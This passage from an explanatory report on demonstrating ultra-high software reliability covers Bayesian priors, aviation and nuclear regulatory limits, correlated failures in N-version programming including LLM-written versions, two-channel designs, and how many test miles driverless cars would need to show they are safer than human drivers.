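| 90% | 1 in 10 | 3.9 in 100,000 | 3.9 in 1 million |
| 99% | 1 in 100 | 3.7 in 1 million | 3.7 in 10 million |

An assessor who initially thought every failure probability equally likely would estimate it at about one in 1,000 after the shorter test. Starting with 90% confidence that the system never fails would make the estimate about 25 times lower. Raising that confidence to 99% would improve the estimate about as much as doing ten times as much testing.

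Aviation's target of one failure per billion hours is still impractical to demonstrate. If each hour counts as one demand, showing an expected failure rate that low takes 39 million failure-free hours with a 90% prior and 3.7 million with a 99% prior. Ten copies running continuously would need about 42 years to complete even 3.7 million hours.

Strigini and Povyakalo use the same idea to predict how long a system will run without failing. Software with no faults never fails, so the chance of surviving any period is at least the probability that it has none. Suppose a fleet of cars completes a year without a failure of a particular safety system. With a 50% prior that the system has no faults, their formula gives at least an 83% chance that the fleet will complete another year of equal use without such a failure. With a 90% prior, the chance is at least 97%. An assessor using Littlewood and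 Strigini's ignorance formula would say 50%. For longer periods, this minimum chance falls toward the prior probability that the software has no faults.

A prior can look cautious and still lead to overconfident conclusions. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that a system has no faults, and that if it has any, every failure probability from zero to one is equally likely. Before testing, this assessor expects a faulty system to fail on half of all demands. Most such systems would quickly fail a test, so after only 98 clean demands the assessor will be 99% sure that the system has no faults. This happens because the prior gave very little weight to faults that rarely cause failures. The assessor will then predict a 99.5% chance of surviving another 98 demands, while the worst-case method guarantees only 83%.

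A single failure disproves the claim that the system never fails and removes most of the confidence based on that claim. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this realistic. When a supposedly faultless product fails because of its design, its makers normally withdraw it and look for the fault, and the repaired version needs a new assessment.

The 90% probability is hard to justify. Strigini and Povyakalo acknowledge that evidence on how often development methods produce faultless software is not widely available, although companies that keep good records may have some. Zhao (2016), in *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, developed ways to calculate this probability from past projects and formal proofs, and found some of the results very conservative. Conservative Bayesian inference stops analysts from adding hidden assumptions to an expert's beliefs, but the expert still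 has to justify those beliefs.

### What a strong prior is worth for driverless cars

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to driverless cars. In its example, a company aims for a death rate 100 times lower than the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Before road testing, an assessor is 90% confident that the car meets this goal. A simple safety system that can stop the car might justify such confidence, because engineers can verify it more easily than the machine-learning software that does the driving.

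This assessor needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95% sure that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor who starts only 10% confident that the car is that safe needs 476 million. The usual calculation, which uses no prior, gives 275 million.

The saving is less impressive given how confident the first assessor already was. A car that meets the company's goal is far safer than human drivers, so before the test this assessor was at least 90% sure that the car was at least as safe as they are. The 69 million miles raise that confidence only from 90% to 95%. By the same formula, an assessor would have to start about 50% sure that the car meets the goal to need as few miles as the usual calculation's 275 million.

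The method requires many more miles once deaths have occurred. Suppose there have been 43 deaths, and the assessor wants to be 95% sure that the death rate is at least 20% below the human one. Even with the strong prior, the method requires 79 billion miles. A conventional Bayesian calculation that treats every rate as equally likely beforehand requires 6.4 billion. Zhao and colleagues defend the larger figure because it does not depend on unstated optimistic assumptions.

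### When the car or its surroundings change

The method also lets an assessor give partial weight to evidence gathered before a change. Zhao and colleagues considered a car that had completed its 69 million miles and then received new software or moved to another city. If the assessor is certain that the change makes the car no less safe, all the old miles still count and the car needs no more. If the assessor is 99% sure, the car needs about 19 million more miles without a death, and if the assessor is 80% sure, it needs about 170 million more.

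The last figure is more than twice what the original car needed because, as Zhao and colleagues explain, the assessor had strong direct evidence about the original car but knows only that the new version is probably no worse. The example is artificial in this respect, because an assessor with good reasons to trust the original safety system would normally have checked whether the new version still contains it, and could state that as a separate belief.

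*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives a way to reuse operating evidence when conditions change. In its example, a car has driven in a city through autumn and winter, and the assessor wants to know how reliable it will be in spring and summer with the same software. Difficult situations make up 14% of those the car meets in the colder months and 9% in the warmer ones. The assessor is 80% confident that the car fails in no more than one situation in 10,000 in each period, and 90% confident that it is no more likely to fail in the warmer months than in the colder ones. Given these beliefs, 1,000 situations without a failure in the colder months can replace about 120 in the warmer ones. The benefit of more driving in the colder months levels off because it cannot resolve the doubt about how the two periods compare. The framework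 does not yet cover software updates.

Other recent papers examine assumptions about the data. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that intervenes when a car's planned movement looks dangerous. The monitor can fail by braking needlessly or by not braking when it should. If the log records each failure but not its type, an assessor can reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion even when trying to interpret the log cautiously. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) drops the assumption that trials are independent. In its analysis, more tests without failures can eventually lower an assessor's confidence, unless the assessor allows for the possibility that the system has no faults.

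### What aviation regulators accept

Aviation's software standard has kept essentially the position that Littlewood and Strigini criticised in 1993. The 2011 edition, DO-178C, quoted by Daniels and Tudor, still gives no guidance on methods for predicting reliability, for the same reason as before. It also states that developing software to one of its levels does not imply a failure rate for that software. Developers instead have to meet a list of objectives, such as checking that the code matches its requirements, with 71 objectives for the most critical software and 26 for the least critical level that has any.

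Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, suggest a rationale for this practice. Meeting more objectives gives regulators more confidence that the software has no faults capable of causing a catastrophe. High enough confidence can support the requirement that no such failure occur in the life of the whole fleet. But regulators also need protection in case the software does have a fault. Otherwise, they could be 90% sure that it is faultless and still accept a 10% chance that it has a fault that will crash one flight in a hundred.

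Flight tests give limited protection because Rushby and colleagues assume only about 1,000 of them, while an aircraft type may make between 100 million and a billion flights in service. They propose that regulators need confidence only in the first six months of service, when few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without a failure, the additional flights support a prediction for the next period, when the fleet is larger.

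*Evaluating the Assessment of S/W Fault-Freeness*, a presentation of the same theory by Littlewood, Rushby and Strigini, gives a condition for this to work. The flights completed so far should exceed a tenth of all flights, past and future, that the prediction covers. A thousand test flights would then support a prediction for the first 9,000 flights in service, which ten aircraft making five flights a day would complete in six months. The paper describes the guaranteed chance of avoiding failure as well above the prior probability that the software has no faults. That description is generous, because with a 90% prior and exactly a tenth of the flights completed, the guaranteed chance is about 93%.

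The theory explains how regulators could reasonably approve software without demonstrating a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours, but it does not establish that their confidence is justified. Rushby and colleagues proposed asking regulators how many of 100 approved systems they would expect ever to fail because of certain kinds of fault, then comparing the answers with service records. The theory also implies that some of the missing evidence comes from early service with passengers aboard.

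Leaving software without a failure rate can distort the rest of a safety analysis. Ashmore imagines a system that fails if one critical part fails, or if both a computer and its mechanical backup fail. The critical part fails once in 100,000 uses and the backup once in 100. If analysts give the software an implausibly low failure rate, the critical part appears to be the main danger. If they can't justify a rate below one failure in 100 uses, the computer and its backup would fail together once in 10,000 uses, assuming independent failures. That is ten times as often as the critical part, so engineers who improved the critical part first would be addressing the smaller risk.

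### The nuclear limit of one in 10,000

British nuclear regulators have limited the reliability figures that operators may claim. The original target for the Sizewell B shutdown software was one failure in 10,000 demands, which was stricter than the target it was tested against. Bishop and colleagues report that experts could not agree that the evidence supported the original target with enough confidence, and that a review of the whole plant then found that one in 1,000 was enough.

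The Office for Nuclear Regulation's (ONR) current guide, *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), treats one failure in 10,000 demands as the lowest failure rate that anyone can justifiably claim for a single computer-based safety system, the same limit that Littlewood and Strigini reported in 1993. ONR leaves open the possibility that better software engineering could support a stronger claim, and it scheduled the guide's next major review for December 2026.

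Operators must justify a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands. If their justification is not strong enough, ONR expects them to assume that a computer-based system fails on about three demands in ten. To claim a lower failure rate, they must show that the developers followed good practice throughout, and independent specialists must examine the finished software. ONR highly recommends statistical testing, but expects the case for software to rest mainly on other kinds of analysis.

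Testing can demonstrate ONR's limit of one failure in 10,000 demands, but this takes about 30,000 failure-free demands at 95% confidence or 46,000 at 99%, the latter being roughly nine times as many as in the Sizewell B test. Littlewood and Strigini say in their 2011 review that they never proposed such a universal limit. They argue that what an assessor can claim depends on the system and the evidence, and should change as both improve. That is fair in theory, since a program small enough to test exhaustively could justify a much stronger claim. But a fixed limit helps a regulator facing complex software and ambitious developers, because it puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to exceed it.

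The limit applies to one system, and plants may need far more protection than one system can provide. In *Safety systems* (2024), ONR expects at least two ways of performing a safety function even when the required failure probability is between one in 100 and one in 10,000. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini reported that the protection system of a proposed British reactor, the UK EPR, had to fail no more than once in a billion demands. A single computer-based system at ONR's limit would be 100,000 times more likely to fail than that, so the designers would have to combine several systems.

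## Why redundancy does not remove the need to test

Combining several systems is a standard defence against parts that break or wear out. If one flight computer loses power, another can take over. Butler and Finelli think it reasonable to treat such breakdowns as independent if the computers have separate housings and power supplies and enough shielding. Two systems fail independently when the failure of one makes the other no more likely to fail.

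Running extra copies of a program does not protect against a fault in the program itself, because every copy fails on the same inputs. In N-version programming, several teams therefore write their own versions from the same specification, without talking to each other. All the versions run at once, and the system acts on the majority's answer.

Suppose each of three versions fails once in a million runs, and the system fails when any two fail together. If the versions fail independently, a given pair fails together once in a trillion runs. There are three pairs, so the system fails about three times in a trillion runs. To show that one version meets its limit, testers would need three million runs (3/p) without a failure, which takes about five weeks at one run a second. Showing the system's failure rate directly would take more than 30,000 years at the same pace.

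### The chance of failing together

The system fails when at least two versions fail on the same run. Butler and Finelli write the probability of this as

P(1 and 2) + P(1 and 3) + P(2 and 3) − 2 × P(1, 2 and 3)

The last term corrects for runs on which all three versions fail, which the other terms count three times. If failures are independent, P(1 and 2) is P(1) × P(2), and testers need only measure each version separately. Otherwise, each pair's chance of failing together is added to the total without being multiplied by another small number.

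The system therefore fails at least as often as any pair of its versions fails together. For the system to meet a target of one failure in a billion hours, each pair must fail together less than once in a billion hours. Testers would need 3 billion hours without a joint failure to show this, as they would for a single program.

Unless the versions fail independently, their individual failure rates are a poor guide to the system's. At one run a second, a system of independent versions would fail about once in 100 million hours. Butler and Finelli calculate that if the versions are not independent, the chance of system failure in any hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100. The upper figure is twice the true maximum of about 1 in 185, because the system fails only when two versions fail. But even 1 in 185 is worse than the 1 in 280 of a single version, so voting can in principle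 make a system less reliable.

A long test might not expose the problem. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions failed independently, the chance of a joint failure in any hour would be about one in 10 billion. If the true figure is one in 10 million, a century of testing would still have about a 92% chance of producing no joint failure. Testers who took the absence of joint failures as evidence of independence would think the system more than 300 times as reliable as it is.

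Experiments can therefore refute independence, but they cannot confirm it for systems in the ultra-high band. To observe joint failures within a reasonable time, researchers have to study versions that fail together fairly often.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Knight and Leveson reported the best-known experiment of this kind in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. They used a different set of tests for each program to avoid filtering the same faults out of all of them. They then ran every program on the same million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program.

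Six programs never failed, and the average program failed about 700 times. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) gives 127 as the number of such inputs expected if the programs failed independently. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, which requires a count 2.33 standard deviations above the expected number. Their count was about 100 standard deviations above it, so the 99% level understates their evidence.

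About half of the 45 faults Knight and Leveson found appeared in more than one program. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different answers when a computer rounds the numbers. In their preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities, so the students had not just learned the same mistakes from the same teachers.

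Algirdas Avizienis, a computer scientist at UCLA who had helped propose N-version programming, and several former students disputed the result. They argued that Knight and Leveson had used a small problem, casual methods and too little testing. They pointed to a UCLA study of six versions in which developers removed 82 faults before accepting the programs and found only one identical pair.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA study had counted shared faults but had not tested whether failures were independent. Different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They also noted that a NASA-led study of 20 programs, developed by methods close to UCLA's, had also rejected independence. Their defence of their result is convincing, but the critics could still be right that stricter methods would leave fewer shared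 faults. Neither side had run a controlled comparison to find out.

When Knight and Leveson combined their programs into voting trios, the average trio failed about 40 times in a million inputs, compared with 700 for the average single program. If the programs had failed independently, the average trio would have failed about once. Voting helped a great deal, but a calculation that assumed independence would have overstated the trios' reliability by a factor of about 40.

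*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. It used 23 language models to write the program in three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the initial tests. Two or more of these 48 programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected if their failures were independent. The specification asked about the smallest circle that could contain three points, but the most common mistake, made by many programs, was to calculate the circle passing through all three, which can be larger.

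| Experiment | Failures per million inputs, average single program | Failures per million inputs, average voting trio |
|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 700 | 40 |
| NASA-led study | 6,000 | 200 |
| Ron and colleagues | 387 | 131 |

Ron and colleagues regard their result as strong evidence for N-version programming with AI. However, one very bad program accounted for more than half of the single-program failures. Without it, the average program would have failed 173 times, not much more than the average trio, so voting mainly protected against that one program.

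### Why separate programmers make the same mistakes

Programmers who work separately can still find the same parts of a problem hard. Knight and Leveson asked their students which parts had given them the most trouble, and the answers were surprisingly similar. Eckhardt and Lee built a mathematical model around this idea, and Littlewood and Miller later extended the model. In it, each input has a difficulty, which is the chance that a program written for the job will fail on that input.

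Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each version fails on 10% of the hard inputs and on none of the others. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000. If these failures were independent, two versions would fail together on one input in a million. But on a hard input, the chance that both fail is 10% of 10%, or 1%. Since 1% of inputs are hard, the two versions fail together on one input in 10,000, which is 100 times as often. A system that needs only one of the two to work still fails only a tenth as often as either version alone.

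The error from assuming that programs fail independently grows as hard inputs become rarer. If only one input in a million were hard, joint failures would be a million times as common as independence predicts. The assumption is therefore likely to be least accurate for very reliable programs, where the remaining faults affect only a few unusual inputs. Testing can add to the problem. Knight and Leveson suggest that it may catch one programmer's slips more easily than misconceptions that many people share.

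*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) gives Littlewood and Miller's general formula for the chance that versions A and B fail together. It is the product of their separate failure probabilities, plus the covariance of their difficulties. The covariance is positive if the inputs that are hard for A tend to be hard for B. If the teams use methods that make different inputs hard, it can be zero or negative. When it is negative, the versions fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. This is a good reason to make teams work in different ways. But an assessor who wants to claim a particular failure rate needs to know the covariance, which is as hard to measure as joint failures are.

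Language models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong answers would have produced a match a third of the time. More accurate models agreed on their mistakes more often, even when they came from different companies. This measure includes only questions that both models got wrong, so it does not show how often two models fail on the same question.

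In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. Giving weak models the same vote as strong ones may explain part of the shortfall, but models that got a question wrong also chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

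### Pairing a tested system with a very simple one

Butler and Finelli left open the possibility of calculating a system's reliability without measuring joint failures directly. Littlewood and Rushby found a way to do this for a design with two channels, which are systems that can each bring the equipment to a safe state. Channel A is complex and almost certainly has faults, but testers can measure how often it fails. Channel B does only the essential job and is simple enough that it may be perfect, meaning that it will never fail to do that job. The Sizewell B reactor, with its 100,000 lines of shutdown software and its simple backup, inspired the idea.

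The two channels can fail together only if A fails and B is imperfect. B is either perfect or imperfect for all demands, so its imperfection does not make A more likely to fail on the particular demand that arrives. Hard inputs therefore no longer create a dependence between the two events. Littlewood and Rushby also assume, very cautiously, that an imperfect B fails every time A does. The system's probability of failure on a demand is then at most

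(probability that A fails on the demand) × (probability that B is imperfect)

The first number can come from a failure-free run. The second is the chance that a team using these methods on this problem would produce an imperfect program. An assessor has to estimate it from the simplicity of B, any mathematical proofs about B and the absence of failures in tests. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between one in 100 and one in 10,000 credible, but concede that nobody has experience of making such estimates.

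The assessor must also allow for causes that could defeat both channels at once, such as a shared sensor or a mistaken safety requirement. Littlewood and Rushby add a separate probability for these, and suggest one in 100,000, which matches a limit that British nuclear guidance recommends. If channel A fails once in 1,000 demands and channel B has a one in 100 chance of being imperfect, multiplying these gives another one in 100,000, so the total is about two in 100,000.

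Improving B further brings little benefit. If the chance that B is imperfect were one in 1,000, the total would fall only to 1.1 in 100,000, the figure in *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*. Even if B were certainly perfect, the total would still be one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the one in a billion required of the UK EPR's protection system.

An incident on an Airbus A340 in 2005 shows why assessors need to allow for shared causes of failure. Two engines stopped during a flight from Hong Kong to London because their tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the fuel, and the aircraft relied on whichever one it rated as healthier. A fault in that computer stopped its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored fuel levels, but the warning system suppressed its alarm unless both computers had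 failed. Both the fuel control and the backup alarm were disabled because the faulty computer was rated as healthy.

*Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) extends this work by dropping the assumption that an assessor's beliefs about the two channels are independent. Littlewood and Rushby summarise the paper's rule as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that A fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000, and 90% sure that B's chance of being imperfect is below one in 10,000. The assessor can then be 85% sure that the system fails on fewer than one demand in 100 million, but the rule puts no limit on the failure rate if the remaining 15% doubt proves justified.

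Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, extend the argument to systems that run continuously and must finish each calculation by a deadline. They think this argument could support a claim of fewer than one missed deadline in 10 million hours, which would reach the ultra-high band. But the figure covers only timing, and it holds only if the engineers chose the right deadlines.

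They also give an example of how a claim of perfection can go wrong. In 1994, researchers published a correctness proof for a method of checking message timing on a car's internal network. Engineers had used the method on at least 20 million cars by 2007, when other researchers found an error in it. Burns and Littlewood conclude that the error would not have caused missed deadlines, but an assessor who relied on the proof during those 13 years would still have been too confident.

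The two-channel argument works best when equipment has a safe state that either channel can bring about. Either channel can shut down a reactor, for example, although a false alarm in one will sometimes cause a needless shutdown. For aircraft, Littlewood and Rushby suggest that a simple monitor could watch a complex flight system and raise an alarm when it behaves dangerously. Because an aircraft can't just stop in flight, another system must then take over, and engineers have to show that it is reliable too.

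## How many miles would show that driverless cars are safer than people

Driverless cars have an easier safety target than aircraft systems. In the US, about one person dies per three million hours of driving, so a car that only has to match human drivers may cause deaths over 300 times as often as aviation rules allow any single catastrophic failure condition to occur. A car can also usually stop at the side of the road when something goes wrong. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the American research institute RAND, calculated how much test driving it would take to show that a car meets even this easier target.

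By the end of 2015, the 55 driverless cars Google was testing had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. They had 11 crashes, two of which caused injuries and none of which killed anyone. Human drivers would cause an average of 0.014 deaths over that distance, so the absence of deaths was very weak evidence that the cars were safer. By the 3/λ rule, it showed at 95% confidence only that the cars caused fewer than about 230 deaths per 100 million miles, a limit more than 200 times the human rate.

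### Three questions about test driving

Kalra and Paddock used the 2013 US death rate, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, as their benchmark for human drivers. To convert miles into years, they imagined 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour. This fleet, larger than any they knew of, would cover about 22 million miles a year.

They first asked how far the cars would have to drive without a death to show that their death rate is no higher than the benchmark. For 95% confidence, the failure-free formula from earlier, n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p), gives 275 million miles, or 12.5 years for the imagined fleet. (As Zhao and colleagues showed, a strong prior can reduce the distance.)

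A lower confidence level would shorten the test. Kalra and Paddock mention that carmakers sometimes use 50% for vehicle components, which would require 64 million miles. In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) report that an example in ISO 21448, an international standard for automated driving and driver assistance, uses 67%. That would require about 100 million miles. They warn that lowering the confidence level without a good reason could look like negligence.

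The second question was how far the cars would have to drive for testers to estimate their death rate to within 20%. The precision depends on the number of deaths, which has to be

x = (1.96 ÷ 0.2)² ≈ 96

The 1.96 is the bell-curve value for 95% confidence. If the cars kill people at the same rate as human drivers, they would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years, to cause 96 deaths.

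Finally, Kalra and Paddock asked how far the cars would have to drive to show that they are safer than people. The answer depends on how much safer they really are. It also depends on statistical power, which is the chance that a test detects a difference of a given size if it exists. If H is the human death rate and λ is the cars' true rate, the number of miles is

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) ÷ (H − λ))²

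Here 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence and 0.842 to 80% power. Cars that are 20% safer than people would need to drive 11 billion miles to show it, which would take just over 500 years. After 5 billion miles, they would have only a 50% chance of passing the test.

If A is the improvement as a fraction of the human rate, the formula for the miles needed becomes 567 million × (1 − A) ÷ A². Small improvements therefore take a huge number of miles to detect. Cars that are 5% safer would need 215 billion miles, which would take the imagined fleet nearly 10,000 years.

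Kalra and Paddock observe that safer cars are harder to assess because they give testers fewer failures to count. This is true of estimating a car's death rate, but showing that a car is safer than human drivers takes fewer miles the safer it is. If a car were ten times as safe as human drivers, estimating its death rate to within 20% would take 88 billion miles. Showing that it was safer than they are would take far fewer, because its record would soon differ clearly from theirs. A regulator deciding whether to allow the car needs this comparison more than a precise rate.

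The regulator could also use a weaker test, suggested by Kalra and Paddock, that shows only that the cars are at most slightly worse than people. If the cars are really 20% safer and the regulator would tolerate a death rate 10% above the human one, their formula gives about 5 billion miles instead of 11 billion.

### Injuries and crashes

Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so the required distances are proportionally shorter. The table gives Kalra and Paddock's results, with the years for a fleet of 100 cars in brackets.

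| What the test should show, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| A 20% improvement, with 80% power | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

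Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, suggested that crashes might be a better measure than deaths. Seat belts and airbags will still protect people in driverless cars, so fewer crashes should mean fewer deaths. Bishop estimated from RAND's graph that this would take about a million miles of driving, which 100 cars could cover in a year at 10,000 miles each.

Human drivers have about 174 reported crashes for every death. A crash count is a good guide to deaths only if driverless cars have a similar ratio, and they may not, since they make different mistakes. If they had 20% fewer crashes but each crash was twice as likely to kill someone, their death rate would be 60% higher than the human one. Testers could not measure driverless cars' ratio of crashes to deaths without waiting for deaths. Counting injuries is a compromise, because injuries are closer to deaths in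 severity and still about 70 times as common.

The human figures for crashes and injuries are also less reliable than those for deaths, because people often don't report minor accidents. Kalra and Paddock give estimates of 103 injuries and 382 crashes per 100 million miles, including unreported cases. If a company recorded every crash, however minor, and compared its rate with the reported human rate of 190, its cars would look about twice as dangerous, relative to human drivers, as they are.

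### Where the approximation breaks down

For cars that are 80% safer than people, Kalra and Paddock's third formula gives 177 million miles. That figure can't be right, because even a car that never killed anyone would have to drive 275 million miles to show that it was at least as safe as people.

The formula approximates the number of deaths with a bell curve, which Kalra and Paddock say is suitable when testers expect more than 30 failures. Cars that are 80% safer would cause an average of 0.4 deaths in 177 million miles. At 80% power, the expected number of deaths falls below 30 once the cars are more than about 31% safer. Once they are more than 74% safer, the formula gives fewer miles than the failure-free minimum.

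The trouble comes from the upper bound behind the formula. After x deaths in n miles, it is

(x + 1.645√x) ÷ n

If there are no deaths, the bound is zero, so a car that had driven ten miles without killing anyone would pass. At 177 million miles, cars would pass only if they had caused no deaths. Cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 14% chance of passing, nearly three times the intended 5%.

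The exact upper bounds given earlier for tests with failures avoid the problem. They are calculated from the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each number of deaths. Betschinske and colleagues use the distribution in the same way. The tester can also use it to work out how often a safer car would pass.

If driverless cars are 80% safer than people, a test that allows no deaths takes 275 million miles, and the cars have a 55% chance of passing it. Allowing one death lengthens the test to 435 million miles and raises that chance to 75%. Allowing two lengthens it to 578 million miles and raises the chance to 87%, making this the shortest test with at least 80% power. That is more than three times the approximate figure. The next table gives the same figures for other improvements in safety.

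| True improvement over people | Kalra and Paddock's formula | Exact calculation | Deaths allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11 billion miles | 13 billion | About 120 |
| 50% | 1.1 billion | 1.8 billion | 12 |
| 80% | 177 million | 578 million | 2 |
| 90% | 70 million | 435 million | 1 |

Most of the error comes from using the cars' own death rate to estimate how much the number of deaths would vary by chance. The 5% risk is the chance of wrongly passing cars that are as dangerous as human drivers, and the number of deaths would vary more for such cars. A standard formula in OriginLab's *Algorithms (PSS: One-Sample Poisson Rate Test)*, the documentation of a statistics program, uses the benchmark rate (here, the human death rate) for this part of the calculation. It gives 586 million miles for an 80% improvement, very close to the exact answer, although it too relies on the bell curve.

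The correction strengthens Kalra and Paddock's conclusion that a fleet of 100 cars could not practically demonstrate any improvement between 5% and 90%. Their own formula implies that such a fleet would need only about three years to demonstrate a 90% improvement, but the exact calculation gives 20 years.

Testers also have to fix the number of allowed deaths before they start. Suppose a company plans to drive 275 million miles without a death, extends the test to 435 million after one death, and extends it again to 578 million after a second. Cars no safer than people would then have about a 9% chance of passing at some stage, instead of 5%. Betschinske and colleagues recommend that testers who want the option to extend use sequential tests, whose rules allow for repeated looks at the results. Such tests are useful when failures occur, but they seldom reduce the minimum distance.

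### Deaths that come together and a benchmark that moves

The Poisson calculation assumes that deaths happen one at a time and independently, but a single crash can kill several people. In the test that allows two deaths, one crash that killed three people would fail the cars, while two crashes that killed one person each would not. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) avoids this problem by counting fatal accidents instead. But there are fewer fatal accidents than deaths, so the test requires more miles. If each fatal crash killed 1.1 people on average, the required failure-free distance would rise from 275 million miles to about 302 million.

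Crashes are not fully independent either. Cars in the same fleet run the same software, so a faulty update could cause several fatal crashes in a short time.

Kalra and Paddock treated the human benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as exact, which kept the number of test miles required as low as possible, but they gave several reasons to doubt it. One was that a single year's deaths only estimate the underlying human rate. This matters little, because chance variation in 32,719 deaths is only about half a percent. A more serious reason was that human driving changes over time. The US death rate fell from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because of better vehicles.

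The human death rate has also risen sharply. TRIP's *Addressing America's Traffic Safety Crisis* (2026), from an American transport research group, gives a rate of 1.11 in 2019 and 1.34 in 2020, when people drove 11% fewer miles but more of them died. This one-year rise was as large as the improvement that Kalra and Paddock's 11-billion-mile test is meant to detect. Cars 20% safer than the human drivers of 2021 would have had a death rate of 1.10, the same as the human rate in 2025. A test that lasted several years could therefore show only that the cars were safer than human drivers had been in earlier years.

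Testers also have to choose whose deaths to count in the benchmark. According to TRIP, motorcyclists made up 16% of US road deaths in 2025 but only 0.7% of the miles. Leaving them out would lower that year's benchmark from 1.10 to about 0.93 and raise the failure-free distance to about 320 million miles. Kalra and Paddock included motorcyclists because they might switch to driverless cars, and because these cars could affect the safety of everyone on the road.

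Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, warned in 2025 that companies have an incentive to choose a flattering benchmark. A company might compare its cars' record on easy roads with a human average that includes dangerous ones. It might also count only crashes that were mainly its cars' fault. That would be fair if the human benchmark excluded the same kinds of crash, but if excluding them halved the human rate, the failure-free distance required would double to 550 million miles.

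### Before release and after release

Koopman gave this warning in a discussion of the RAND study among safety engineers on a mailing list in December 2025. He called the study dated, partly because each software update might make earlier driving irrelevant. A company that updated its cars every week would need about 65,000 cars driving day and night to cover 275 million miles between updates. Ladkin disagreed that the calculations were dated. He noted that they led to the same conclusion as the work of Butler and Finelli and of Littlewood and Strigini, which the study did not mention.

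Derek Jones, who writes the blog Shape of Code, accepted that 100 cars would take about 400 years to drive 8.8 billion miles, but he called the calculation "just silly" because real fleets could be much larger. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day on 250 days a year, they would cover the distance in 14 years. He added that Tesla alone sells more than a million cars a year. A million cars used in the same way would take about 17 months.

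Strigini replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether to allow driverless cars into mass use, not whether cars already in mass use have proved safe enough. He compared the problem with certifying an airliner. Regulators know that most types of large airliner have had few accidents, but they have to judge whether a new type will be like most of the others or will be one of the rare types that kill many passengers before engineers correct the design.

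Strigini's distinction answers Jones in the case of the longer tests. To drive 11 billion miles in a year, a company would need about 52,000 cars running day and night, which is already mass use. Even if the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, about 100 people would die during the test. The public would take this risk before the company had the evidence meant to justify it.

Jones has a stronger case when the goal is only to match human drivers. About 1,250 cars running continuously could drive 275 million miles in a year, so a well-funded company could do this before selling cars to the public. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had passed 200 million miles without a human driver by February 2026. Kalra and Paddock's imagined fleet would have needed nine years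 to drive that far.

Tests before release usually have a trained driver behind the wheel, which makes them safer but harder to interpret. If the driver takes over and prevents a crash, engineers have to work out what the car would have done alone and whether anyone would have died, so the count of deaths depends partly on their estimates. Without the driver, engineers can count deaths directly, but passengers and other road users bear the full risk.

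A company can also start with a small fleet and expand it only if its safety record is good, much as a new aircraft type enters service a few planes at a time. This limits the harm a dangerous car can do before somebody notices, but it makes testing harder to distinguish from use.

### Releasing cars that are only slightly safer

In a second RAND study, Kalra and David Groves estimated the harm from delaying driverless cars. Kalra's view there was nearly the opposite of the argument that these cars should stay off the road longer because their safety is hard to prove in advance. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) documents their model, which estimates road deaths each year in a future with driverless cars and in one without them.

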